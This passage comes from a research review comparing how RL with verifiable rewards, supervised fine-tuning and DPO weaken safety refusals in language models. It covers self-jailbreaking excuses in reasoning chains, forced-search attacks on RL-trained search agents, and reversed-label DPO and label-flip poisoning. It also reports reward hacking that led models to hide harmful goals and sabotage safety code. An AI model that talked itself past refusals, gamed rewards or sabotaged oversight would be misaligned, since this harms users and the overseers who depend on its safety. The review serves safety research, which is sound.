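|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
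| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
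| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

(The changes come from unrounded rates.)

Harm rose in four of the six RLVR runs. The average change is negative only because of the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to about 60% of the requests and so had few refusals to lose. The REINFORCE++ run affects the average most; the other five runs average about +0.2 points.

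The REINFORCE++ run probably did not make the model as much safer as the drop in its rate of harmful answers suggests. On I-BeaverTails, HarmBench's classifier marked 62.6% of the answers as harmful before training and 38.0% after, but the separate harm score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The classifier's instructions exclude vague or very short answers, so the rate may have fallen because the model gave vaguer or shorter harmful answers rather than because it refused more often.

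Cho and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model this run started from. They describe the trained model as a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but list its mathematics results under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If it had started as the instruct model, its harmfulness rate would have risen by 25 points, and the pooled result for RLVR would be quite different. The first description is probably right, because the trained model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the mathematics model's 65.6% and far below the instruct model's 91.4%.

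Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, gives the view better support. RLVR raised its score on MATH500, a subset of MATH, from 64.6% to 78.2%, and its score on AIME24, a harder competition set, from 0.3% to 15.6%. Its harmfulness rate rose by only 2.6 points, so a large gain in mathematics doesn't have to bring a large rise in harmful answers. But this model had not gone through the instruction tuning that normally teaches refusals, so the run can't show whether those refusals would have survived.

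The three runs that began with instruct models test the claim directly. Their harmfulness rates rose by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points, an average of 2.3. These increases are small, and the smallest could easily be chance, but they are in the opposite direction from the pooled figure.

The narrow interval around the pooled figure can also mislead, because it seems to count each pair of answers as a separate observation and so mainly reflects uncertainty about the choice of requests. Results vary far more between runs, from −20.4 to +4.0 points. Treating each of the six runs as one observation gives an interval from about −13 to +7 points, so RLVR on another model could either raise or lower harm.

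### Both methods on the 32B model

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the only starting model in the study that went through both methods. Its results on the largest set, on the other four combined and on mathematics were:

| Training | I-BeaverTails, harmful answers | Other four sets, harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 9.6% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 9.3% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
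| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 19.1% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% | 29.2% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

RLVR produced 58 more harmful answers per thousand on I-BeaverTails. This increase is almost four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The other four sets show no overall loss. Their 418 requests in total might be too few to detect a small effect, or the damage might be confined to kinds of harm that these sets hardly cover.

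SFT did more damage than RLVR on both measures, but the amount depended heavily on the SFT model. Across all requests, s1.1-32B gave harmful answers 19 points more often than OpenThinker-32B. OpenThinker-32B gave them only 11 points more often than the RLVR model, and on hate speech it was slightly safer than the untouched model. The choice of SFT data therefore made a larger difference here than the choice between RLVR and OpenThinker-32B. The 24.75-point average comes from only two SFT models, so it is a weak guide to SFT in general.

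A more serious problem is that RLVR may have preserved most of the 32B model's refusals simply because it changed the model so little. RLVR raised the model's AIME24 score from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more correct answer out of thirty, while SFT raised it to 60.0% and 53.3%. On MATH500, RLVR added 0.6 points and SFT added 10 or more. The 7B instruct model fits the same pattern. After mathematics training, it improved only on AIME24 and lost a point on both GSM8K and MATH500. Cho and colleagues treat the mathematics results as a sanity check and do not compare the methods at an equal gain in skill.

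The RL and SFT models were also trained on different material. Cho and colleagues name GSM8K as their training set in one place and MATH in another, but either way the RL model practised on fairly short problems and wrote its own solutions. The SFT models copied long reasoning traces from other models, which changed how they reason before answering, regardless of any effect on their skill. The gap might have been smaller if RL had produced equally long reasoning or SFT had taught short solutions.

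Results from outside safety research suggest that it matters a good deal which model writes the solutions used for SFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT lost ability on a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned Qwen model also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside its training. The study did not measure refusals, but it gives a reason to think that some of the harm blamed on SFT comes from a poorly matched teacher model.

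Plain SFT can also be a poor way to use good data. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned several instruct models on GSM8K's own training problems, and some became substantially worse at GSM8K. SFT with an adaptive penalty on changes to the model did better than plain SFT on GSM8K and also reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HEx-PHI. Comparing RL, with its KL penalty, to SFT with no penalty gives RL an advantage that SFT could partly share.

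The test prompts may also have skewed the comparison. Cho and colleagues began every answer with an instruction to think step by step and left out any system message. They had trained their RLVR models with the same wording, but the SFT models had learned with different formats. Removing the instruction changed the 32B RLVR model's harm scores. The researchers sensibly recommend using one template for all models, but a template can still suit some models better than others, and these results don't show which method the wording favoured.

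### Training on the same problems

A fairer test would start each method from the same instruct model with safety training, use the same problems, stop at the same level of skill and then count refusals. The first three conditions are not hard to meet. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) trained a small mathematics model on 2,048 GSM8K problems with each method. The SFT version solved 191 of 256 test problems and the RLVR version solved 188, a gap within the three percentage points the researchers had allowed for a match. They were studying how to remove reasoning skills and did not measure refusals. Their RLVR model also started from the SFT one, so any refusals lost during SFT would have been missing from both.

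Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came closer to such a test. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models with SFT and with GRPO on the same tasks, including Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the answers and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on. The results after Countdown training, in percentage points, were:

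| Model | Method | Gain on Countdown | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

(A negative loss is a small improvement.)

GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT on the puzzle and lost almost nothing elsewhere, so RL's limited damage doesn't come from teaching the model less. When the training tasks were instruction following and general knowledge, GRPO's average loss for these two models was never above 3.4 points, while SFT's ranged from 5.6 to 38.5. Lower learning rates reduced the damage from SFT but also kept it from reaching the same skill, much as Feng and colleagues found when they trained models on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to the fact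 that RL trains on the model's own current answers.

Two of the five other tasks in the Countdown average were safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but the average does not show how the models did on them. The average could hide a ten-point loss on each under GRPO only if scores on the other three tasks rose by about seven points each. Training on an arithmetic puzzle is unlikely to raise them that much, so a large loss of safety is improbable. The average could still hide a loss of a few points, like the one in the 32B model.

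The SFT average is harder to interpret because SFT may have damaged the models' general abilities more than it made them compliant. After Countdown training, the Qwen model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 36.5% to 0.4%, and the Llama model's fell from 41.6% to zero. Only separate figures for refusals and for the quality of the harmful answers could show which effect was larger.

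In a wider but less controlled comparison, models trained with SFT again did worse than those trained with GRPO on toxicity, but they did better on stereotypes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested published reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters against ordinary instruct models. On prompts likely to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for the instruct models, 31.4 for the GRPO models and 41.9 for the SFT models. When the system prompt forbade toxic language, the scores were 13.5, 20.9 and 40.9. The GRPO models agreed with stereotypes in 14.4% of their answers to neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for the instruct models and 4.5% for the SFT models.

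Neither measure counts refusals of harmful requests, and the models differ in more than their training method. At least one of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, had already learned from another model's reasoning traces before its RL training began, so its results reflect both SFT and RL. One of the SFT models comes from the same s1.1 series as the more harmful SFT model in the Amazon and Duke study, so it is not fully independent evidence. Still, the rise in stereotyping is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding correct reasoning leaves the rest of a model's behavior unchanged.

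SFT also made the models refuse more in some settings. When Kini and colleagues asked for moral judgements on short everyday scenarios, the instruct models refused 0.5% of the time, the GRPO models 15.8% and the SFT models 82.7%. The SFT models would have looked very cautious if judged only by how often they refused, but they were also the most toxic.

The word "refusal" has also caused some confusion in this debate. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, claims that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR. Its evidence concerns factual questions that a model would have declined before RLVR because it lacked the answer. A checker that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing, which makes a model less reliable but does not by itself make it more likely to help with a crime.

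For plain harmful requests, a study of a different kind of task gives this view some support. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examined Qwen and Llama models trained with RL to look things up with a search tool. The models largely kept the refusals of the instruct models they came from, but those refusals were much easier to overcome once something prompted the models to start searching.

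## The view that reward-based training for reasoning and agents brings its own safety losses

A model can still refuse plain harmful requests after task RL and yet be less safe than before. Cho and colleagues found little change after RL on mathematics and code, but they tested models without tools on single questions. Some researchers argue that the damage appears outside such tests. Task RL teaches a model to reason at length, to use tools such as a search engine, and sometimes to cheat the program that scores it. Any of these habits can bypass a refusal that would appear intact in a single-question test.

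The rewards in this section are for correct answers, successful searches and code that passes its tests, not for harm. Huang and colleagues consider RL more destructive than SFT when the reward favours harm. Without a harmful reward, the comparison is much less settled, partly because many of the "reasoning models" in these studies were trained with SFT alone or with SFT followed by RL.

### Reasoning towards compliance

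Yong and Bach (2025) describe in *Self-Jailbreaking* how a reasoning model's chain of thought can lead it from recognising a harmful request to fulfilling it. A jailbreak is normally a trick in the user's prompt, such as a false claim to be a security tester. In self-jailbreaking, the model produces such an excuse itself. If asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, it may note that this is a crime, suppose that the user is testing the shop's defences, which the request never mentioned, and then give a plan. Other chains of thought treat the request as fiction, suggest some good that might come of it, or speculate about a legal exception.

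Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The models these were built on gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, a lower threshold than that of Qi and colleagues, who counted only answers with the worst grade. Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest must have some other cause.

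The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. Simple forgetting, one of the explanations Qi and colleagues offered for the effects of SFT, therefore fits these results poorly.

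Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses caused the compliance or merely accompanied it by examining the internal activations of one model, s1.1-7B. Other researchers had made it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about a thousand worked solutions. Yong and Bach found one direction in the activations associated with complying and another associated with perceiving a request as harmful. In 102 hand-checked cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse, the compliance measure changed by −0.2 and perceived harm by +0.1. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm after the excuse also brought back refusals.

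The excuses therefore account for some of the compliance with harmful requests, at least in this model, but not all of it. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already leaned towards complying, while the instruct model leaned strongly against it.

### Which reasoning models learned by RL

Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking as common to both training methods, but their nine models are unevenly divided between them:

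| Training | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning traces | s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| SFT and RL | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |
| RL only | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Unknown | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

Yong and Bach list the Nemotron model under RL, but they explain in a footnote that its RL began from a DeepSeek distilled model, which had been trained by SFT. It could have learned to self-jailbreak at either stage. That leaves one model trained by RL alone. It did self-jailbreak, and its rate of harmful answers is somewhere between 60% and 95%, far above anything Cho and colleagues saw when they applied RL to instruct models. However, Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", without saying whether they used the pretrained version or the one with safety training. If they used the pretrained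 version, it had few refusals for RL to remove.

RL could plausibly produce the habit. On a mathematics problem, a chain of thought that gives up gets no reward, while one that finds some way to reach an answer may get the full reward, and GRPO then reinforces every token in that chain. A model might carry this persistence over to requests it should refuse, and SFT on its traces could pass the persistence on to other models. The s1.1 training data contained none of the common excuse phrases that Yong and Bach looked for, so the SFT models did not simply copy their excuses. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on a model trained by RL alone, and the experiments on internal activations used only an SFT model.

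The choice of baseline can easily mislead. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained with SFT, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers are scored from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). On questions about deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the instruct model 0.91. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few refusals to lose in Cho and colleagues' tests. Much of the gap may reflect safety training that the reasoning model never had.

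Their second comparison avoids this problem because Qwen3-8B uses the same weights whether its reasoning is on or off. Its score on deception was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Reasoning can therefore lower safety by itself, regardless of how training changed the model's refusals. A test that switches reasoning off, or leaves room only for a short answer, would miss this loss.

RL can also repair this kind of damage if the reward covers safety. Jia and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model by RL with a safety reward, which improved its safety and slightly raised its score on competition mathematics. SFT on the same safety data improved safety and left the mathematics score about the same. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts RL from the model's own unsafe reasoning. A monitor marks the point where a chain of thought turns unsafe, training resumes from there, and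 the model earns a reward if it still reaches a safe answer. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss in mathematics.

Repairing the safety of models trained by SFT seems to take little extra data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the data for s1.1-7B and retrained it from the instruct model. Its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. About 37% of the safe answers still had excuses in their reasoning, so the model had mostly learned to refuse despite them. Yong and Bach did not try this remedy during task RL, which has no written answers to mix the examples into.

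### Searching before refusing

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, often over many steps. The main safety study of agents trained by task RL is Yang, Padarha and colleagues' *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe* (2025), later expanded and retitled *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They trained the pretrained and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer factual questions using a search engine.

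The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the correct one. In the later version of the paper, a correct answer scored 1.0 if the response followed the expected order of thinking, searching and answering, and 0.8 if it did not. A wrong answer in the expected order scored 0.3 if the search had found the correct answer, and 0.2 otherwise. A response with no answer and no proper structure, such as a plain refusal, scored 0. The training questions were harmless, so RL never punished a refusal. But it taught the models that searching is the normal step before answering, and no part of the reward depended on whether a query was harmful.

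Yang and colleagues then gave the models 299 harmful requests. A judge model graded refusal, the safety of the answer and the safety of each search query from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. These are average grades, not percentages of requests refused. The results for the instruct models, searching a local copy of Wikipedia, were:

| Model | Condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
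|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No RL | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After RL | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After RL, one search forced first | 71.8 | 65.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After RL, ten searches forced first | 61.7 | 50.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No RL | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | After RL | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | After RL, one search forced first | 74.0 | 73.2 | 12.6 |
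| Llama-3.2-3B | After RL, ten searches forced first | 68.8 | 59.0 | 34.8 |

When the researchers did not intervene, the RL-trained models usually began by refusing harmful requests, and Qwen then often searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. When the researchers made the response begin with a search, the first query tended to repeat the harmful request. The results gave the model material for an answer, and it often followed up with narrower queries. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the habits of refusing and searching, where whichever comes first tends to shape the rest of the response.

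The effect also appeared in larger models. The refusal score of Qwen2.5-32B, trained with GRPO and connected to the live web, fell from 96.0 to 80.8 after one forced search and to 72.6 after ten.

The first version of the paper reports that these attacks lower refusal rates by up to 60%, which makes the fall sound larger than it was. Yang and colleagues divided each fall by the gap between the RL-trained instruct model and an RL-trained model that had never learned to refuse. In the case behind the 60% figure, Qwen's average refusal grade fell 29 points, from 91.1 to 62.1. The later version divides each fall by the starting grade instead, and the largest is 33.3%.

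A model could also get a high refusal grade and still give harmful answers. In one variant, the researchers began the response with a refusal and then forced a search. Qwen's refusal grade stayed at 92.5, but its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9 because the model went on to look up and report what it had just refused to provide.

### What RL contributed to the search results

Yang and colleagues report that ordinary users, who do not write the opening of a model's response, can get a similar effect by asking the model to start with a search. This works less reliably, and Llama ignored the instruction more than half the time. Even without any attack, 19% of Qwen's search queries were harmful with local search and 23% with web search. More than half of Llama's were harmful, but it made fewer than 25 queries in response to 299 requests, so only about a dozen were harmful.

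A stronger objection comes from the later version's appendix. Instruct models that had never had RL also became less safe when the researchers forced them to search. Qwen without RL scored 75.3 for refusal, 74.8 for answer safety and 37.0 for search safety. The RL-trained Qwen, tested with two ways of forcing a single search, scored 72 to 77, 65 to 73 and 23 to 29 on the same measures. Llama scored 79.2, 78.1 and 22.5 without RL, and 74 to 79, 71 to 73 and about 13 after RL. These figures come from separate test runs, so small differences mean little, but most of the fall in refusal seems to come from forcing the search and not from RL.

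The effect of RL itself is clearer in the models' search queries. The RL-trained models wrote more harmful queries than the instruct models did, and the RL-trained Qwen more often followed one harmful query with another. Yang and colleagues also found that over 200 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose while the queries written under attack became steadily more harmful.

They could prevent this by adding a penalty to the reward whenever the model's activations at the start of a query resembled those of harmful queries. The penalty needed no harmful training data and reduced accuracy only slightly. It brought the models back to the level of the instruct models under the same attack, which for Qwen meant a search-safety grade of about 40 out of 100. *SafeSearch* (2025) targets safety more directly, using RL to reward search agents for both safety and usefulness, with separate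 credit for safe queries. *COMPASS* (2026) objects that such a reward does not cover risky steps other than queries.

### SFT on agent tasks

No study in this group trains the same agent on the same tasks by both methods. The nearest SFT counterpart is the work of Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation or code generation, then tested them on harmful tasks of the same kind, such as spreading misinformation through a website or deleting important system files. The results before and after SFT were:

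| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
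| Gemini-2.0-flash | – | – | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after SFT. Hahm and colleagues call this misalignment, but the refusal rates show two different changes. Llama and Gemini refused much less often. On web tasks, GLM and Qwen had refused almost nothing before SFT, and both refused slightly more after it. Qwen still completed four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because SFT had taught it how to operate a website. An untrained agent that tries to do harm and fails looks safer than it is, and any training that makes it competent, whether RL or SFT, will raise its completion rate.

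Where refusals did fall, the change began with the first words of the response. Before SFT, every refusal Llama gave on the web tasks opened with "I cannot". Afterwards, its most likely opening words were ones that start a task. When the researchers put "I can't" at the start of its responses, the fine-tuned agent refused every harmful web task, though it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones. SFT had therefore made refusals less likely without removing the model's ability to refuse. The search models had also kept their refusals, but a different opening could bypass them.

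SFT on agent data can also change behaviour outside agent tasks, even when the data is benign. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on several sets of agent data, some harmful in origin and some benign. All of the models did worse, by similar amounts, on four tests covering hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but none lost general knowledge. None of the four tests measures refusals.

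### The software around the model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses nearly all plain harmful questions, but in Hahm and colleagues' tests, before any fine-tuning, it refused only 32% of the harmful web tasks and 15% of the code tasks. Part of the reason may be the agent format. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured the format's effect without any training, by comparing models answering directly with the same models inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests by itself, and 20%, 24% and 72% inside three scientific harnesses.

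Harmful compliance stayed the same or fell in some combinations of model and harness. In others, an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request exposed a weakness that was otherwise hard to see. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of requests without a harness and on 38% to 60% with one.

Comparing a trained agent with a chat model would make this effect look like damage done by training. Hahm and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each model in the same format before and after SFT. Yang and colleagues' main table still partly has the problem, because the instruct models in its "No RL" rows had no search engine. The appendix figures for instruct models with a forced search are a fairer baseline.

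### Rewards with loopholes

Reward-based training can teach a model to earn high scores for work that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may find a way to make the tests report success without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this partly to compression, because a reward reduces a wide range of human aims to a simple score and the model can exploit what the score leaves out. SFT has no reward to exploit, although a dataset can contain examples of cheating.

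In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in this way also starts to misbehave in other ways. They told a pretrained model about some possible hacks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt, then ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing code checks. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing harmful aims in roughly half of its answers. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

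The study provides little evidence about the erosion of existing refusals, because a pretrained model has no safety training to lose. The researchers then gave the misaligned model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Someone who checked only its answers to single harmful questions would probably have judged it safe.

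The result is also more of a warning than an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers taught the model about the hacks and chose tasks where the hacks worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating. This suggests that the harm spread because the model had learned to treat cheating as wrong and do it anyway, not because RL updates damage safety in general.

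SFT can also cause this kind of broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests how readily agents exploit flawed scoring, reviews two examples alongside the Anthropic study. In one, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user led to misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. In the other, fine-tuning on many minor reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and, in some cases, to unrelated harmful behaviour. With RL, however, the model can discover the bad behaviour for itself, even when a developer who read through the training data would find nothing wrong.

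Developers may also find it easier to stop training in time with SFT than with RL. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through SFT on insecure code and found that they mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early kept the skill and avoided most of the misalignment. The researchers could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance. In Anthropic's RL runs, misbehaviour rose as soon as the model learned to cheat, so stopping early would help only if the developers noticed the cheating almost at once, even though the reward indicated success.

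## Preference training, ordinary and reversed

Preference training resembles both SFT and RL fine-tuning. Each training example contains a request and two answers, one marked as better. As in SFT, the answers can come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to write any during training. As in RL, the model learns from how the answers compare. Developers use preference training to make models more helpful and to teach them when to refuse. It can also remove refusals if someone marks the harmful answers as better, which is called reversed preference optimization.

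RL samples responses from the model during training and learns by comparing them. Preference training also learns from comparisons but doesn't sample during training, so it helps to separate the effects of the two. Preference training on harmless data should erode refusals more than SFT does if learning from comparisons is enough to cause the damage, and less if comparisons protect refusals. The evidence so far doesn't clearly support either prediction.

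### The DPO loss

The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual RL objective of reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward r, the model that does best on that objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model π* starts from the reference model's probability for each answer y to a request x and raises it more when the reward is higher. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

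r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor sampling:

L = −E log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

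- x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π, π_ref and β are the trained model, the reference model and the penalty weight, as in the RL objective.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over the dataset.

The expression inside σ, called the margin, measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of a refusal and halved that of a harmful answer. If the refusal is the preferred answer, the margin is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

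### What swapping the labels does

The gradient of the loss shows which way each update goes. For a single pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make answer y more likely. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the bracket, so the update now favours the harmful answer over the refusal. It also changes the sign of the margin, and with it the size of the step. In the example above, the factor σ(−margin) is 0.47 with the original labels and 0.53 with the swapped ones, because the model has already moved the wrong way for the swapped labels.

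Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero. The factor is then one half for either labelling, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the first step. This is true no matter how reliably the model initially refuses, because DPO measures only change from the reference.

In both parts of the bracket, as in SFT, the push on a token's raw score depends on one minus the token's probability. A model that refuses reliably gives the words of its refusal probabilities near 1, so the push against them starts weak, while the push towards the unlikely words of a harmful answer starts strong. Early reversed DPO should therefore behave much like SFT on the harmful answers, scaled down by β. The push against the refusal grows as the refusal becomes less likely. SFT has no such term, so it lowers the refusal's probability only by raising the probability of other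 text.

An attacker might be able to swap only some of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) models an attacker who swaps the labels on up to K chosen pairs, while the defender does not know which ones. If a share p of otherwise similar pairs is swapped, the average loss is lowest when σ(margin) = 1 − p. With 10% swapped, that margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, so training still favours refusals. At 50% it is zero, and beyond that training favours harmful answers. Real pairs differ from one another, so an attacker who concentrated the swaps on one kind of request could reverse the model's behaviour on those requests with far fewer swaps.

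Reversed data can be hard to spot because ordinary safety data often contains harmful answers too, marked as rejected. A fully reversed copy contains the same text with the labels swapped, so a filter that searches for harmful text would flag both datasets or neither.

### A reversed reward model

An attacker can also use the same swapped labels for online RL, by training a reward model on them and using it to score the language model's own answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training on swapped labels amounts to changing the sign of the original reward.

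In theory, the two routes lead to the same model, and the formula for π* gives a rough idea of its behavior. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 98% of the time, and the reversed reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The optimal model then complies about 5% of the time with β = 1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.1. A weak KL penalty therefore preserves almost none of the refusals.

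For swapped-label DPO, the attacker must supply two answers to every request, including a harmful one, but the model need not be able to produce that answer yet. With a reversed reward model, the attacker needs to supply only requests, provided that some of the model's sampled answers score better than others. Online training also scores the model's current outputs, so a good reward model will give low scores if the model starts to produce nonsense. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such check because it trains only on the answers in its pairs.

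Experiments on both routes date from 2024. In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, Yi and colleagues studied reversed SFT and reversed preference optimization on open models. They found that fine-tuning could turn them towards harmful content even without a manually curated malicious dataset. In *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult*, Rosati and colleagues reversed the reward during RLHF and found that safety-trained models readily discovered harmful answers that earned it.

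The later harmful-reward experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues support the finding on online RL. The models in these experiments generated their own answers during training, so the results do not show how training on swapped labels in a fixed dataset compares with SFT.

### When teaching refusal removes it

DPO can weaken refusals even when the labels are correct. The loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to answers other than these two. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

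In the first demonstration, which used one-word answers, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. A language model represents each word as a vector, and the training update moves along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction can happen to favour "Yes".

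The same thing happened to refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from a model for each harmful request in SORRY-Bench and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a general reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, because the models already refused most requests. DPO on these pairs had the following effect:

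| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
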